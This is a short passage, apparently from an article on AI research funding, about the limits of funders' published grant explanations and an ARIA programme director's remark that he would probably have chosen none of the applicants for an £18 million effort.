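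Funders' published reasons may also be incomplete. Berkeley staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation of the 2016 grant before it was published. Such a review is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it gives funders little reason to be blunt about a professor's ideas. University salaries, volunteer work and private donations may not be publicly recorded anywhere.

Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Funders rarely discuss such refusals publicly, and he did so only because ARIA interviewed him about the change of course. The teams' proposals for the £18 million would show more reliably than any list of grants whether specialists thought they could build the AI he wanted.
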